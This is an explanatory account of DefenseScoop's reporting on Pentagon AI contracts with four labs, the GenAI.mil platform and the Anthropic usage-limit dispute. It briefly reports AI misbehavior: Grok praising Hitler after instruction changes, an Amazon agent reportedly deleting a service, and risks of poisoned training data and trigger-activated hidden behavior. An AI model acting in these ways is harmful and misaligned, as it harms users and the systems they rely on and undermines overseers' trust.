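# DefenseScoop's reporting on Pentagon contracts with frontier AI labs

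## DefenseScoop and the 2025 contracts with four AI labs

DefenseScoop is a US trade news site that covers military technology. Since June 2025 it has reported on the Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, four frontier AI labs (companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models). The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since a 2025 executive order. The dealings began with four contracts worth up to $200 million each. They later included GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial models, and Anthropic's refusal of the military's terms for using its model, Claude.

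Scoop News Group, which also publishes FedScoop, CyberScoop, AIScoop, StateScoop and EdScoop, started DefenseScoop in September 2022. At the launch, Scoop News Group (2022) described the site's intended readers as the defense community, from the military's IT specialists to the Pentagon's senior political leaders. Jon Harper, the first managing editor, is now editor-in-chief. Brandi Vincent, a reporter there from the start, covers new technologies and the policies that govern them.

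DefenseScoop's publisher, Scoop News Group, earns money from the industry its reporters cover. On its website, it invites companies to promote their brands on its news sites, and it also runs conferences and sells sponsored articles. Google Public Sector, the government sales arm of one of the four labs, underwrote the publisher's AI Week and sponsored DefenseScoop's *Google’s Scott Frohman Talks AI Innovation at Google Cloud Next*, an interview with one of Google's sales staff. The interview carries a notice naming Google as the sponsor.

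### Ceilings, prototypes and usage policies

A contract ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement. In these four deals, the amount the government had legally committed, or "obligated", was far smaller.

All four were other transaction agreements, flexible contracts that the Pentagon can use to have a company build a prototype. These agreements are generally exempt from the statutes and regulations that govern most Pentagon purchases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* (2019). Contracting officials write the terms for each deal rather than using a standard set, according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. Pentagon officials told the GAO that this flexibility gives them less oversight of a contractor's costs, and that many programs switch to a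 standard contract when production starts. The public also has less information, because these agreements do not appear on USAspending.gov, the government's main spending website, as the journalist Jack Poulson pointed out in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* (2026). Poulson also put the sum committed to OpenAI at about $2 million, against "widespread claims" of $200 million.

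A usage policy is a company's rules for how customers may use its models. The company can change these rules without anyone else's agreement, so they are a weaker safeguard than a contract term. OpenAI's policy banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and Google dropped a similar ban in 2025, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

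### The awards of June and July 2025

The Pentagon announced the OpenAI deal on the evening of June 16, 2025, in its daily list of contracts. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) put the deal's value at $200,000,000, with $1,999,998, or about 1 percent, committed at signing and completion expected in July 2026. OpenAI was to develop prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" is the Pentagon's word for its office work. The buyer was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), whose job is to spread AI through the military.

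Harper's report the next day, DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects*, gave the $200 million and the end date but left out the $2 million. A competitor, Breaking Defense, included the smaller figure in *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*, but oddly contrasted the deal with big Pentagon IT contracts that spread a headline sum over many years and guarantee only a small part of it. The $2 million was itself only 1 percent of the $200 million, and the one-year schedule did not last.

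OpenAI launched OpenAI for Government alongside the contract, bringing its existing work with agencies such as NASA, the Treasury and the national laboratories under one name. Through the program, OpenAI (2025) offered governments its most capable models in secure environments and, on a limited basis, custom models for national security. The company presented the CDAO contract as the program's first partnership. It gave health care for service members and their families, data on purchasing programs, and cyber defense as examples, and did not mention warfighting.

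Harper sent questions to the CDAO and also got comments from OpenAI. An anonymous official told him that OpenAI would "prototype agentic workflows to address our hardest challenges" and that deals with other labs would follow within weeks. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the applications were still undecided, that the project could lead to a follow-on production agreement, and that every use had to fit company policies which "prohibit its use for the development or use of weapons". OpenAI's launch statement had referred to the policies but not to the weapons prohibition. Breaking Defense received the same wording the same day.

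The weapons statement is in tension with another passage in Harper's article, though he did not point this out. Because so little was known about the contract, he listed the warfighting uses that the CDAO had set out in 2024 for a separate AI unit, including weapons development and testing. The list did not describe OpenAI's contract, but it was a fair guide to what the office meant by warfighting.

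On July 14, CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI alongside OpenAI's, each with a $200 million ceiling. The stated aim was to develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas", meaning tasks in which an AI system takes a series of actions. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* explains that ordinary generative AI can plan a vacation, while an agent can also book the hotel with your credit card. The CDAO did not specify the mission areas.

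DefenseScoop's account of that day, *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms*, relies on the CDAO's announcement and the companies' posts. "Mega contracts" refers to the contracts' ceilings, which total $800 million across all four companies. The government had committed $1,999,998 to each of the three new deals, the same amount as for OpenAI, according to the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025). Those commitments total just under $8 million, and Breaking Defense warned at the time that the CDAO might never exercise the options that made up the rest.

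The Pentagon's July notice has no entry for xAI. It instead lists AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco, on the same terms as Anthropic and Google. xAI presumably contracted under that name, though neither the Pentagon nor the CDAO explained the listing. How xAI came to be chosen is disputed. In September 2025 the Office of Senator Warren (2025) cited a former Pentagon contracting official who said that the xAI contract "came out of nowhere" after months in which other companies had been under consideration. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether Elon Musk, who owns xAI and had until shortly before been a government adviser, had received undue favor. The contract record for AIQ Phase, reproduced in HigherGov's *HQ08832590015*, classes the award as openly competed, but that form entry does not establish how officials made the choice. DefenseScoop mentioned Musk's government role and his falling-out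 with President Trump, but did not look into the selection.

### The question of testing

Vincent's August 2025 article for DefenseScoop, *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, is the most original piece in this early coverage because it grew out of her questions about a matter the announcements had not addressed, rather than out of a press release. She asked the CDAO what early work had shown that the military could trust these models for its own purposes, and whether the office had yet made any awards under the four deals.

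A defense official responded to the first question by email, writing that the Pentagon would "assess both the opportunities and risks of frontier AI models" as part of the prototyping and was using "risk management practices throughout the technology lifecycle". The official declined to elaborate when Vincent followed up, and would not directly answer the question about awards. The CDAO therefore did not say whether it had tested the models before signing.

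Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, found the reply needlessly evasive. He was the first head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, one of the offices that merged into the CDAO in 2022. He told Vincent that she had given the officials "a softball" and they had missed it. He said they could have answered that they would work with each company to understand its test and evaluation, the checks the military uses to establish that a system is safe and works before anyone relies on it. He also wanted to know whether the labs had handed over their model weights, the numbers learned in training that in effect are the model. A government that holds the weights can examine a system far more thoroughly than one that can only send it prompts.

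Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, formerly worked on safety engineering at OpenAI. She argued that proper testing takes much longer than the Pentagon had taken over these contracts, and that the models' published results would probably fall short of the military's standards for critical systems. The Pentagon had also just halved the office that oversees operational testing. As an example of what can go wrong, Khlaaf cited xAI's Grok, which had recently praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI changed its standing instructions. She reasoned that if a company can skew a model's behavior that easily, an adversary can too.

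Anthropic was the only one of the four companies to reply. Its official said that the company does "rigorous safety testing", pointed to an early certification under an international standard for managing AI, and cited public leaderboards that ranked Claude as the most resistant to manipulation and the least prone to making things up. The official gave no details about tests with or for the military. The certification covers how a company manages its AI work, and the leaderboards do not measure performance on military tasks. The official also said "we do not share our model weights", which ruled out, for Anthropic at least, the deeper government access that Shanahan had hoped for.

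There is a reasonable case for the CDAO's approach. The office was paying companies to find out what they could build, not buying a finished system, and by OpenAI's own account nobody yet knew what the applications would be. Nobody can test a workflow for planning logistics before it is built, and a model that does well on general tests may still fail at that job. Shanahan was happy for the military to "play around" with the models, provided that the companies' tests and its own gave it good grounds for confidence before it used them in operations. Khlaaf herself allowed that some experiments and research projects may not need formal testing.

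She denied that these contracts belonged in that category, since the Pentagon had announced them as a way to address critical national security challenges. Experiments also carry risks. If engineers fine-tune a model by training it further on sensitive military data, an outsider may be able to recover some of that data from the model's answers. Someone may have planted false material in the huge web datasets used to train a commercial model, or hidden behavior in the model that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Even in office tasks such as coding or sorting data, errors can affect important decisions.

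Khlaaf's strongest point is about fine-tuning, because the labs planned to do it. Anthropic said when announcing its award that it would develop "working prototypes fine-tuned on DOD data". The risk begins during prototyping, so a promise to test before deployment comes too late to address it. How serious the risk is depends on who can access the fine-tuned model, which the Pentagon has not disclosed. But Khlaaf's conclusion that the models had "clearly not been appropriately assessed" goes further than the evidence. Vincent established only that the CDAO would not describe any testing before the awards, and it may have done some.

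### Which kind of contract

The August article also gets the contract type wrong. In June DefenseScoop had correctly called the OpenAI deal an other transaction agreement, but in August it described all four deals as indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity (IDIQ) contracts. Under an IDIQ contract, the government settles the terms with a supplier, then places orders over a fixed period without deciding in advance how much it will buy. It generally commits money order by order. The Pentagon's list for July 14 includes IDIQ contracts, such as a $17 million contract with Ternion for Marine Corps software, on which the government committed nothing at signing. The same page lists each of the three AI deals as a "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement", with nearly $2 million committed on day one. Anthropic also used the term "other transaction agreement" in its announcement.

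The mistake affects how readers would judge the CDAO. If the office had been ordering services under an IDIQ contract, one would expect it to have checked the product first, and its silence would look worse. A prototype agreement is consistent with its account that testing would happen during development. The mistake also bears on Vincent's question about whether the CDAO had made any awards under the deals. She did not get an answer from the official, but the Pentagon had already published the amount it committed to each deal at signing.

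More than a year later The Intercept obtained over 400 pages of the contract paperwork through a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, working with the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The government had blacked out large parts. What remains fits the June description. All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for purposes that ranged from logistics and intelligence to warfighting. (The Intercept is suing OpenAI over its use of copyrighted articles, which it disclosed in its coverage.)

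### Risk forecasting and permitted uses

The documents bear directly on the argument about testing because the companies were to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", predicting the dangers their own future models might pose. The stated reason was that the labs know best what is coming and could help the Pentagon "to avoid strategic surprise and to mitigate the associated risks". They would also take part in tabletop exercises (simulated scenarios played out in discussion) and give briefings on how their models perform.

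This lends some support to the CDAO's claim in 2025 that looking at risks was part of the prototyping. It doesn't meet Khlaaf's demand for an independent assessment of the companies' claims about their products. She told The Intercept that having labs report on their own risks is a conflict of interest, and that the forecasts they have published offer little evidence and favor speculative dangers that suit them. The Pentagon may well have run its own tests as well. The contract passages that The Intercept published describe no such tests before or after the awards, but the redactions are too heavy to rule them out.

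The Pentagon could also give the labs datasets for measuring performance on military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would comment on its AI strategy, and Google would also brief it on adversaries' AI tactics. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told The Intercept that engineers were working with the military on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". The published passages refer more generally to refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems", which could include targeting but does not name it.

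On paper, the OpenAI agreement was extended past July 2026. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, its contract record, shows that the end date moved from June 15, 2026 to June 15, 2027, and that the money committed rose by one dollar, to $1,999,999. The record dates from March 31, 2026, so it would not show anything the Pentagon added later. Anthropic had called its own award a two-year agreement from the outset, and by August 2025 HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* listed an end date of July 14, 2027, a year after the date in the Pentagon's notice. Perhaps July 2026 was meant only as the end of a first stage.

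Later versions of the contracts also add new deliverables, which the government blacked out. A version of the OpenAI contract dated February 27, 2026 extends the company's work to classified networks and allows its engineers to work inside military commands, including in what the contract calls "warfighting support settings". The government blacked out the entire section headed "System Oversight". The Intercept noted that the Google and xAI documents it had received contain no such section, but the government had not yet handed over those companies' contracts for classified work, which might include one.

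One passage in the OpenAI contract remains in dispute. A version labeled P00003 provides for "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". A refusal is when a model declines to do what a user asks, usually on safety grounds. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the Pentagon had proposed this wording in a draft and the company had rejected it. The Pentagon said that the phrase is in no active contract with OpenAI. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was labeled a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. A separate document shows that both sides signed some version of P00003 on February 6. When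 The Intercept published, the Pentagon had promised the correct text but not produced it, and the passage under the same heading in the February 27 contract is blacked out. OpenAI's denial may be accurate, but by the company's own account, the Pentagon asked for models that seldom refuse.

OpenAI's account of its limits has also changed since it spoke to DefenseScoop in June 2025, when its policies ruled out developing or using weapons of any kind. In September 2026 its spokesperson, Nate Evans, told The Intercept that the signed agreement bars mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions, and the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The bans he listed do not cover weapons that a person directs or the development of weapons. The Intercept interprets the agreement, as drafted, as permitting any use that the government considers legal.

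## GenAI.mil and what its users told DefenseScoop

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil on December 9, 2025 to give its staff commercial AI models for unclassified work, starting with Google's Gemini for Government. About three million troops, civilian employees and contractors could use the website, while the labs' prototype work under the 2025 contracts went on mostly out of public view.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told every member of the department to log in, learn the tool and "incorporate it into your workflows immediately". Joint Base San Antonio quoted his message on its website. He added, "AI should be in your battle rhythm every single day."

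Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, unveiled the platform that morning at DefenseTalks, DefenseScoop's own conference. He wanted AI for office work, intelligence and warfighting, and complained that in five years the department had had "very little to show in the way of AI". DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025) relies on his speech and on press releases from the Pentagon and Google, and quotes the complaint without comment. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out GenAI platform to all personnel, using Google’s Gemini* pointed out that Michael was playing down the previous administration's work. The military already had its own chatbots. One of them, the Air Force Research Laboratory's NIPRGPT, launched in June 2024 and had gained 700,000 users by the time it closed in December 2025, according to Air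 & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*.

At the launch, the War Department (2025) said that every tool on the site was cleared for Impact Level 5 (IL5), which made it "secure for operational use". Impact levels are the Pentagon's security grades for cloud systems, and IL5 covers sensitive but unclassified data. The grade reflects how well a system protects its data, not whether a model running on it gives correct answers.

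### The first nine days

DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*, published on December 18, draws on interviews with current and former personnel, from senior officials to junior troops, and with people in the industry. Most spoke anonymously because they did not have permission to talk to the press and feared retaliation. The article includes only about half a dozen people's accounts. They show what those people ran into when they tried to follow Hegseth's order, but not how common any complaint was.

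Some users' trouble with GenAI.mil began with its announcement, a pop-up on government computers with the line "I want YOU to use AI", a quotation about victory and innovation, and a link. A senior Army official said people in the office wondered "if our computers had been hacked". Hegseth's memo and a video he posted that day addressed that worry, but gave little guidance on what to do with the tool.

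The people DefenseScoop interviewed also said that the Pentagon had provided no formal training or proper guide, beyond a ban on uploading personal data. A senior enlisted leader in an Air Force unit said that the tool had "literally been shoved into our face", and refused to use it until somebody explained which tasks it was for. The Pentagon's launch announcement had promised free training for everyone, and Joint Base San Antonio pointed its readers to a training page on the site, so some training probably existed but had not reached these users. Demand also exceeded supply for months. In June 2026 Michael said that 50,000 people had signed up and that there was still a waitlist (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026).

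A defense official told DefenseScoop that people were "furious" that GenAI.mil "brings less capability than NIPRGPT", and that two other military tools, AskSage and CamoGPT, offered more security and more applications. The complaint about NIPRGPT is hard to check because DefenseScoop did not list what it could do that GenAI.mil could not. A senior Army official thought Gemini was one of the best models the military had supplied, if not the best, because its answers read more like natural language. These views are compatible because the first official was comparing the tools' features, while the second was comparing the quality of the writing.

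The most specific technical complaint concerned retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. An ordinary chatbot answers from what its model learned in training. With RAG, the software searches a set of documents for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model to use in its answer, so the answer depends heavily on which documents are in the set. With the military's earlier tools, users or their groups put the set together themselves and could make sure it was accurate and suited to their work.

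The defense official said Google's version appeared to come with a ready-made set of stored web pages, switched on by default. The official called this "catastrophic for accuracy in any context", because someone drafting an important military document could rely on material that nobody in the military had chosen or checked. Users can switch the feature off, but the official doubted a beginner would know to look for the setting.

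The Pentagon had advertised the same feature as a safeguard, saying in its launch announcement that linking answers to Google Search "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations" (statements that a model makes up). That is plausible for general questions, where a decent web page is a better source than the model's memory. Google's system also reportedly marks the passages it has retrieved so readers can check them. "In any context" is therefore too strong, though the official had a better case against making web pages the default for untrained users.

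A Google representative replied that GenAI.mil uses "multimodal RAG", which means it can look things up in images and other media as well as text. The representative also sent a link to a document on how Google curates the index, but did not answer DefenseScoop's specific questions. The Pentagon's research and engineering office, which is responsible for the platform, did not give an interview or answer the detailed questions that DefenseScoop had sent only the day before publication. In February, after several more inquiries, DefenseScoop still found the department "broadly unforthcoming" about how people were using the site and how it was resolving their concerns.

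Several interviewees wanted to know where their prompts went, who could see them, and whether the companies would train models on them. OpenAI later answered the last question for its own product in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), saying that data on the platform stays in the government's environment and does not train its public or commercial models. Other interviewees asked who would be to blame if an AI-written risk assessment for a rifle range contained a mistake and someone got hurt. Tyler Saltsman, the only critic DefenseScoop named, warned that people would paste in plans or tactics to get a better answer. He runs EdgeRunner AI, which builds AI for military units that cannot count on cloud access, so doubts about a cloud service could help his business.

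Some users already found Gemini useful. An infantry corporal gave it an outline of his unit's standard operating procedures, and it covered points he had not thought of. His superiors were pleased, though he warned that everything needed proofreading. A reservist who used it to help write 60-day training plans said the results were acceptable but lacked military terminology and contained some "AI slop". Others mentioned award packages, emails and performance reviews. Some personnel had been using public chatbots for such tasks, and one official worried that this could leak data. The best argument for launching quickly, even without a manual, is that moving those people onto a government system made the military's data safer.

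### Counting users

On February 2, 2026, a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that GenAI.mil had reached 1.1 million unique users. DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* also reported that every branch except the Coast Guard had adopted it as its standard AI platform. The Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, was developing its own tool. The Navy called GenAI.mil its "mandated platform".

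The number of GenAI.mil users kept rising. An official put it at 1.2 million on April 23, Michael at 1.5 million on June 12, and the Department of War at over 1.6 million on June 26. Kelley (2026) reported almost 1.7 million on July 2 in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*.

A unique user is anyone who has used the site at least once, so the total includes people who tried it once in December because Hegseth had told them to, and it can never fall. But in June Michael spoke of 1.5 million people "using AI every day", and *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) repeated this as 1.5 million daily users.

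That was almost certainly wrong. In September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, told DefenseTalks that 1.7 million people "have used" the site and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day". Harper (2026) put the smaller number in the headline, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*. Unless two-thirds of the daily users had stopped using it daily over the summer, Michael had presented the running total as a daily figure. The number of prompts also suggests that he did. In May CDO Magazine (2026) cited a Pentagon post that reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts, about 44 per person since the launch, or two or three a week. Half a million near-daily users would still be a sixth of the workforce, a large number for a tool less than ten months old.

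Two days after Mazol's talk, Defense One's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) gave a figure from another senior official. That weekly figure is higher than Mazol's all-time total of 1.7 million, so at least one of the two is wrong or out of date. Mazol's figure matches the total from early July, so it may have been old. ChatGPT and Grok had joined the platform since then and could have drawn new users.

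The starting figure is just as uncertain. Michael said that the department had only 80,000 AI users in December 2025, while Mazol gave the same number for the start of the second Trump administration, almost a year earlier. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that NIPRGPT alone had reached 80,000 users within three months of its launch in 2024. NIPRGPT eventually had 700,000 users, which makes the growth since then look much less dramatic. The officials may have counted only regular users in their 80,000, but if so, they should not have compared it with a running total.

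None of these numbers measures the tool's benefits. Jacob Glassman, a senior official in the research and engineering office, told DefenseScoop in April that he cared more about efficiency than about user numbers, but that there would not necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for it. He compared the problem to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with PCs. Officials have instead offered anecdotes. Michael said a report to Congress that would have taken 200 hours of staff time now takes five. Glassman said a short-staffed team used GenAI.mil for another such report, which he did not identify, and called the result its best in five years. Both men were promoting the platform, and neither said how long people spent checking the output.

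### The wait for ChatGPT and Grok

For almost nine months, Gemini was the only model on GenAI.mil. On February 9, 2026, the Pentagon announced that it would add ChatGPT. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform* pointed out that the Pentagon gave no date for the addition and did not mention data leaks or wrong answers. The Pentagon had already promised Grok for "early 2026". OpenAI said its custom version of ChatGPT would support "all lawful uses", the standard Anthropic refused to accept in the dispute that kept Claude off the site.

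In June, OpenAI manager Mohammed Husain expected ChatGPT to launch on GenAI.mil within weeks, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (2026). It did not go live until August 31, alongside Grok, according to officials cited that day in Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) gives the fullest explanation for the wait. In February, engineers began work on a version of ChatGPT separate from the commercial one, because sensitive data cannot go into a public product. A former defense official who helped test models for the platform called the process "arduous". The military has to find computing power, keep track of users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will use, and anticipate what people will ask of it. The Defense Information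 Systems Agency builds the environment, and the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could break in or the model could get out.

That explains why the process would take months, but not why it slipped from early July to the end of August, and Nextgov's sources gave no reason for the slip. Grok's delay is even less clear. As of the morning of August 31, Nextgov could find no announced deployment of Grok since the Pentagon signed the deal for it around December.

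Pentagon and OpenAI officials also told Nextgov that they did not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat. OpenAI's reason was partly technical, since ChatGPT needs a connection and a lot of computing power. The product the Department of War announced is for paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration. It includes chat, file uploads and "custom GPTs", which are versions of the chatbot that a user sets up for a particular task.

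### A hundred thousand agents

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) takes the number in its headline from Glassman, who gave it on April 23 at a conference produced by FedScoop, DefenseScoop's sister site. In September an official told DefenseScoop, "I can’t build agents," which seems to contradict the article's claim.

The April number is well supported. On March 10, Google's Kelly (2026) announced Agent Designer, a GenAI.mil tool that lets people with little or no programming skill build an agent by describing the job in ordinary language. By mid-April, users had built more than 103,000 agents and run them 1.1 million times, according to a Pentagon official in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). That is about eleven runs per agent. Since a popular agent can run thousands of times a week,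 many others must have been hardly used. Some of the most popular agents drafted standard documents, such as reports on the lessons of an operation, for a person to review.

Breaking Defense also pointed to the risk of agents doing damage, citing an Amazon agent that reportedly deleted a software service and caused a 13-hour outage. The Pentagon official answered that IL5 authorization showed the agents met "rigorous security controls". Those controls protect information but do not show that an agent will work properly. Robert Malpass, a deputy in the CDAO, praised the office's test and evaluation team for working on safety and reliability, but gave no results.

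The September complaint appears in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), under a photograph of the GenAI.mil task force teaching sailors to build agents. Vincent did not address the mismatch. The anonymous official may not have known about Agent Designer, but more likely had something more capable in mind. The official also complained that GenAI.mil had no API, which would let other software send requests to a model, and could not work inside an email inbox. The official could do in 20 minutes at home, with a paid Claude subscription, what took four hours on government systems.

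On this reading, people could build agents inside GenAI.mil but could not connect them to the programs where users did much of their work. Many of the 100,000 agents were probably closer to a chatbot with saved instructions than to software that can carry out a whole job. Wider access would also need more computing power. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, told DefenseTalks in September that the spread of AI into everything scared him: "We don’t have the capacity."

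A second official who spoke to Vincent was more enthusiastic and had barred staff from bringing in work they had not run through AI at least once, partly to make them learn. Such a rule raises the number of regular users whether or not the work improves.

Since then, DefenseScoop's reporting on results has mostly relied on officials' impressions. In *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*, Mitchell (2026) reported in November on two officials who spoke at an event for the software company Datadog, presented by FedScoop. Neither gave figures or discussed GenAI.mil. Keith Hardiman, the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, said AI had helped with personnel and logistics work, as an aid to people and "not a replacement". Paul Damchik, a technical adviser in Army intelligence, said target recognition software had taken a huge burden off analysts. But he said vendors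 had kept overpromising on automated intelligence analysis, which "doesn’t exist today". At the launch eleven months earlier, Michael had named intelligence as one of three uses for AI.

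## The dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use

The dispute that kept Claude off GenAI.mil began during negotiations over adding it to the platform. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Under this standard, usually called "all lawful purposes", the vendor adds no limits beyond those set by law. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. This account comes from the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

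By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work banned two uses but allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. Both bans had been in the policy for as long as the military had used Claude. During that time, a Pentagon agency gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. So the Pentagon was the side that wanted to change the terms. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier, ordering an "any lawful use" clause in all contracts for AI services.

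DefenseScoop and the court described the weapons limit differently. DefenseScoop said it covered "the development of weapons that can fire autonomously, without human intervention", which would include design work and automatic missile defenses. The court's phrase, "lethal autonomous warfare", is narrower and suggests machines that choose and kill people.

### The Pentagon's case

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and its negotiator with Anthropic, made his argument to a small group of reporters at a microelectronics conference on February 19, 2026. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI use* quotes him at length.

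His main point was that making these rules is the government's job. Congress passes laws on surveillance, the president signs them, agencies write regulations, and the Pentagon complies. A company that adds its own restrictions is making policy "above and beyond what Congress has passed", he said, and "that is not democratic". The argument applies even if Anthropic's rules are good, because voters cannot remove a company's executives and another vendor might impose restrictions that Anthropic's supporters would hate.

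Michael also argued that a person may be too slow to respond if a drone swarm attacks a base or a hypersonic missile from China leaves only 90 seconds to act. He said the military already had regulations on autonomous weapons, and that he wanted guardrails "tuned for military applications".

According to Michael's account in the court record, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on December 4, 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. No commander would want to depend on such a call during an operation. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and Michael was describing an offer to relax a limit.

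### Anthropic's case

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a public statement on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he argued that in a few cases AI could "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values", and that current AI was not yet safe or reliable enough for some uses. He said the company could not "in good conscience" agree to the Pentagon's terms.

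He had given Michael more detailed reasons by email. Anthropic did not think Claude could conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake would be. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes new things possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". This directly answers Michael, because obeying the law protects people only where lawmakers anticipated what the technology can do.

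Michael could reply that Congress should fill the gaps, which is a good objection to a company that tries to govern the military. It is weaker against Anthropic, which was declining to sell the military something, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Michael's missile example is also less convincing than it sounds, because shooting down a missile need not kill anyone, and whether Anthropic's limit would have forbidden it depended on contract language the two men were still drafting.

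### From the Venezuela raid to the lawsuits

Axios, Semafor and other outlets broke much of the news about the dispute. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude, through a contract with the software company Palantir, in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. DefenseScoop relayed reports that Anthropic had asked how its technology was used in the raid, and that Hegseth was considering designating the company a supply chain risk. The designation is a legal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, and it can bar the supplier from defense work.

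DefenseScoop added Michael's remarks and an interview with Emelia Probasco of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Probasco said she couldn't see why a question from Anthropic had upset people. A demand to "play by our rules" would be different, she said, but she hoped the company was asking how to help the military use an unpredictable technology safely. She saw no real security concern in what officials had presented, only "a tussle over control and power".

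The court papers partly support her. They describe a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a military software vendor about Claude's use in an operation, presumably the Venezuela raid. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's performance or about the operation's legality or morality. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

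Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.

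At 3:47 p.m. that day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", a ban that on its face would have covered a contractor's purely civilian work.

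The formal notice reached Anthropic on March 4. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here". The Financial Times reported that day that talks had resumed, and The Washington Post reported that the military was using Claude in its war against Iran, according to *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026). Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

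### The experts' arguments

In DefenseScoop's expert article of February 27, Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, discussed the legal threat and the requirements of 10 U.S.C. § 3252, one of the laws on supply chain risks. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function into it, or otherwise subvert it. The secretary must also find in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". An American company that openly refuses a contract term doesn't much resemble an adversary sabotaging a system, and not renewing its contract would be a less intrusive measure.

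Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, explained that limits trained into a model are hard to remove because the model's behavior comes from its weights as a whole, so there is no single line of code to delete. According to the court order, Anthropic cannot patch Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace the old one. If Claude's training leads it to refuse a task, a new contract alone will not change that.

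But Hansen's point applies only loosely to the two disputed limits, because the dispute was over what the Pentagon had to promise. The court found that the usage policy for Pentagon work was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or see what the military typed into Claude. Anthropic did train the government version of the model to follow human values, so the model might have shown some reluctance whatever the two sides agreed.

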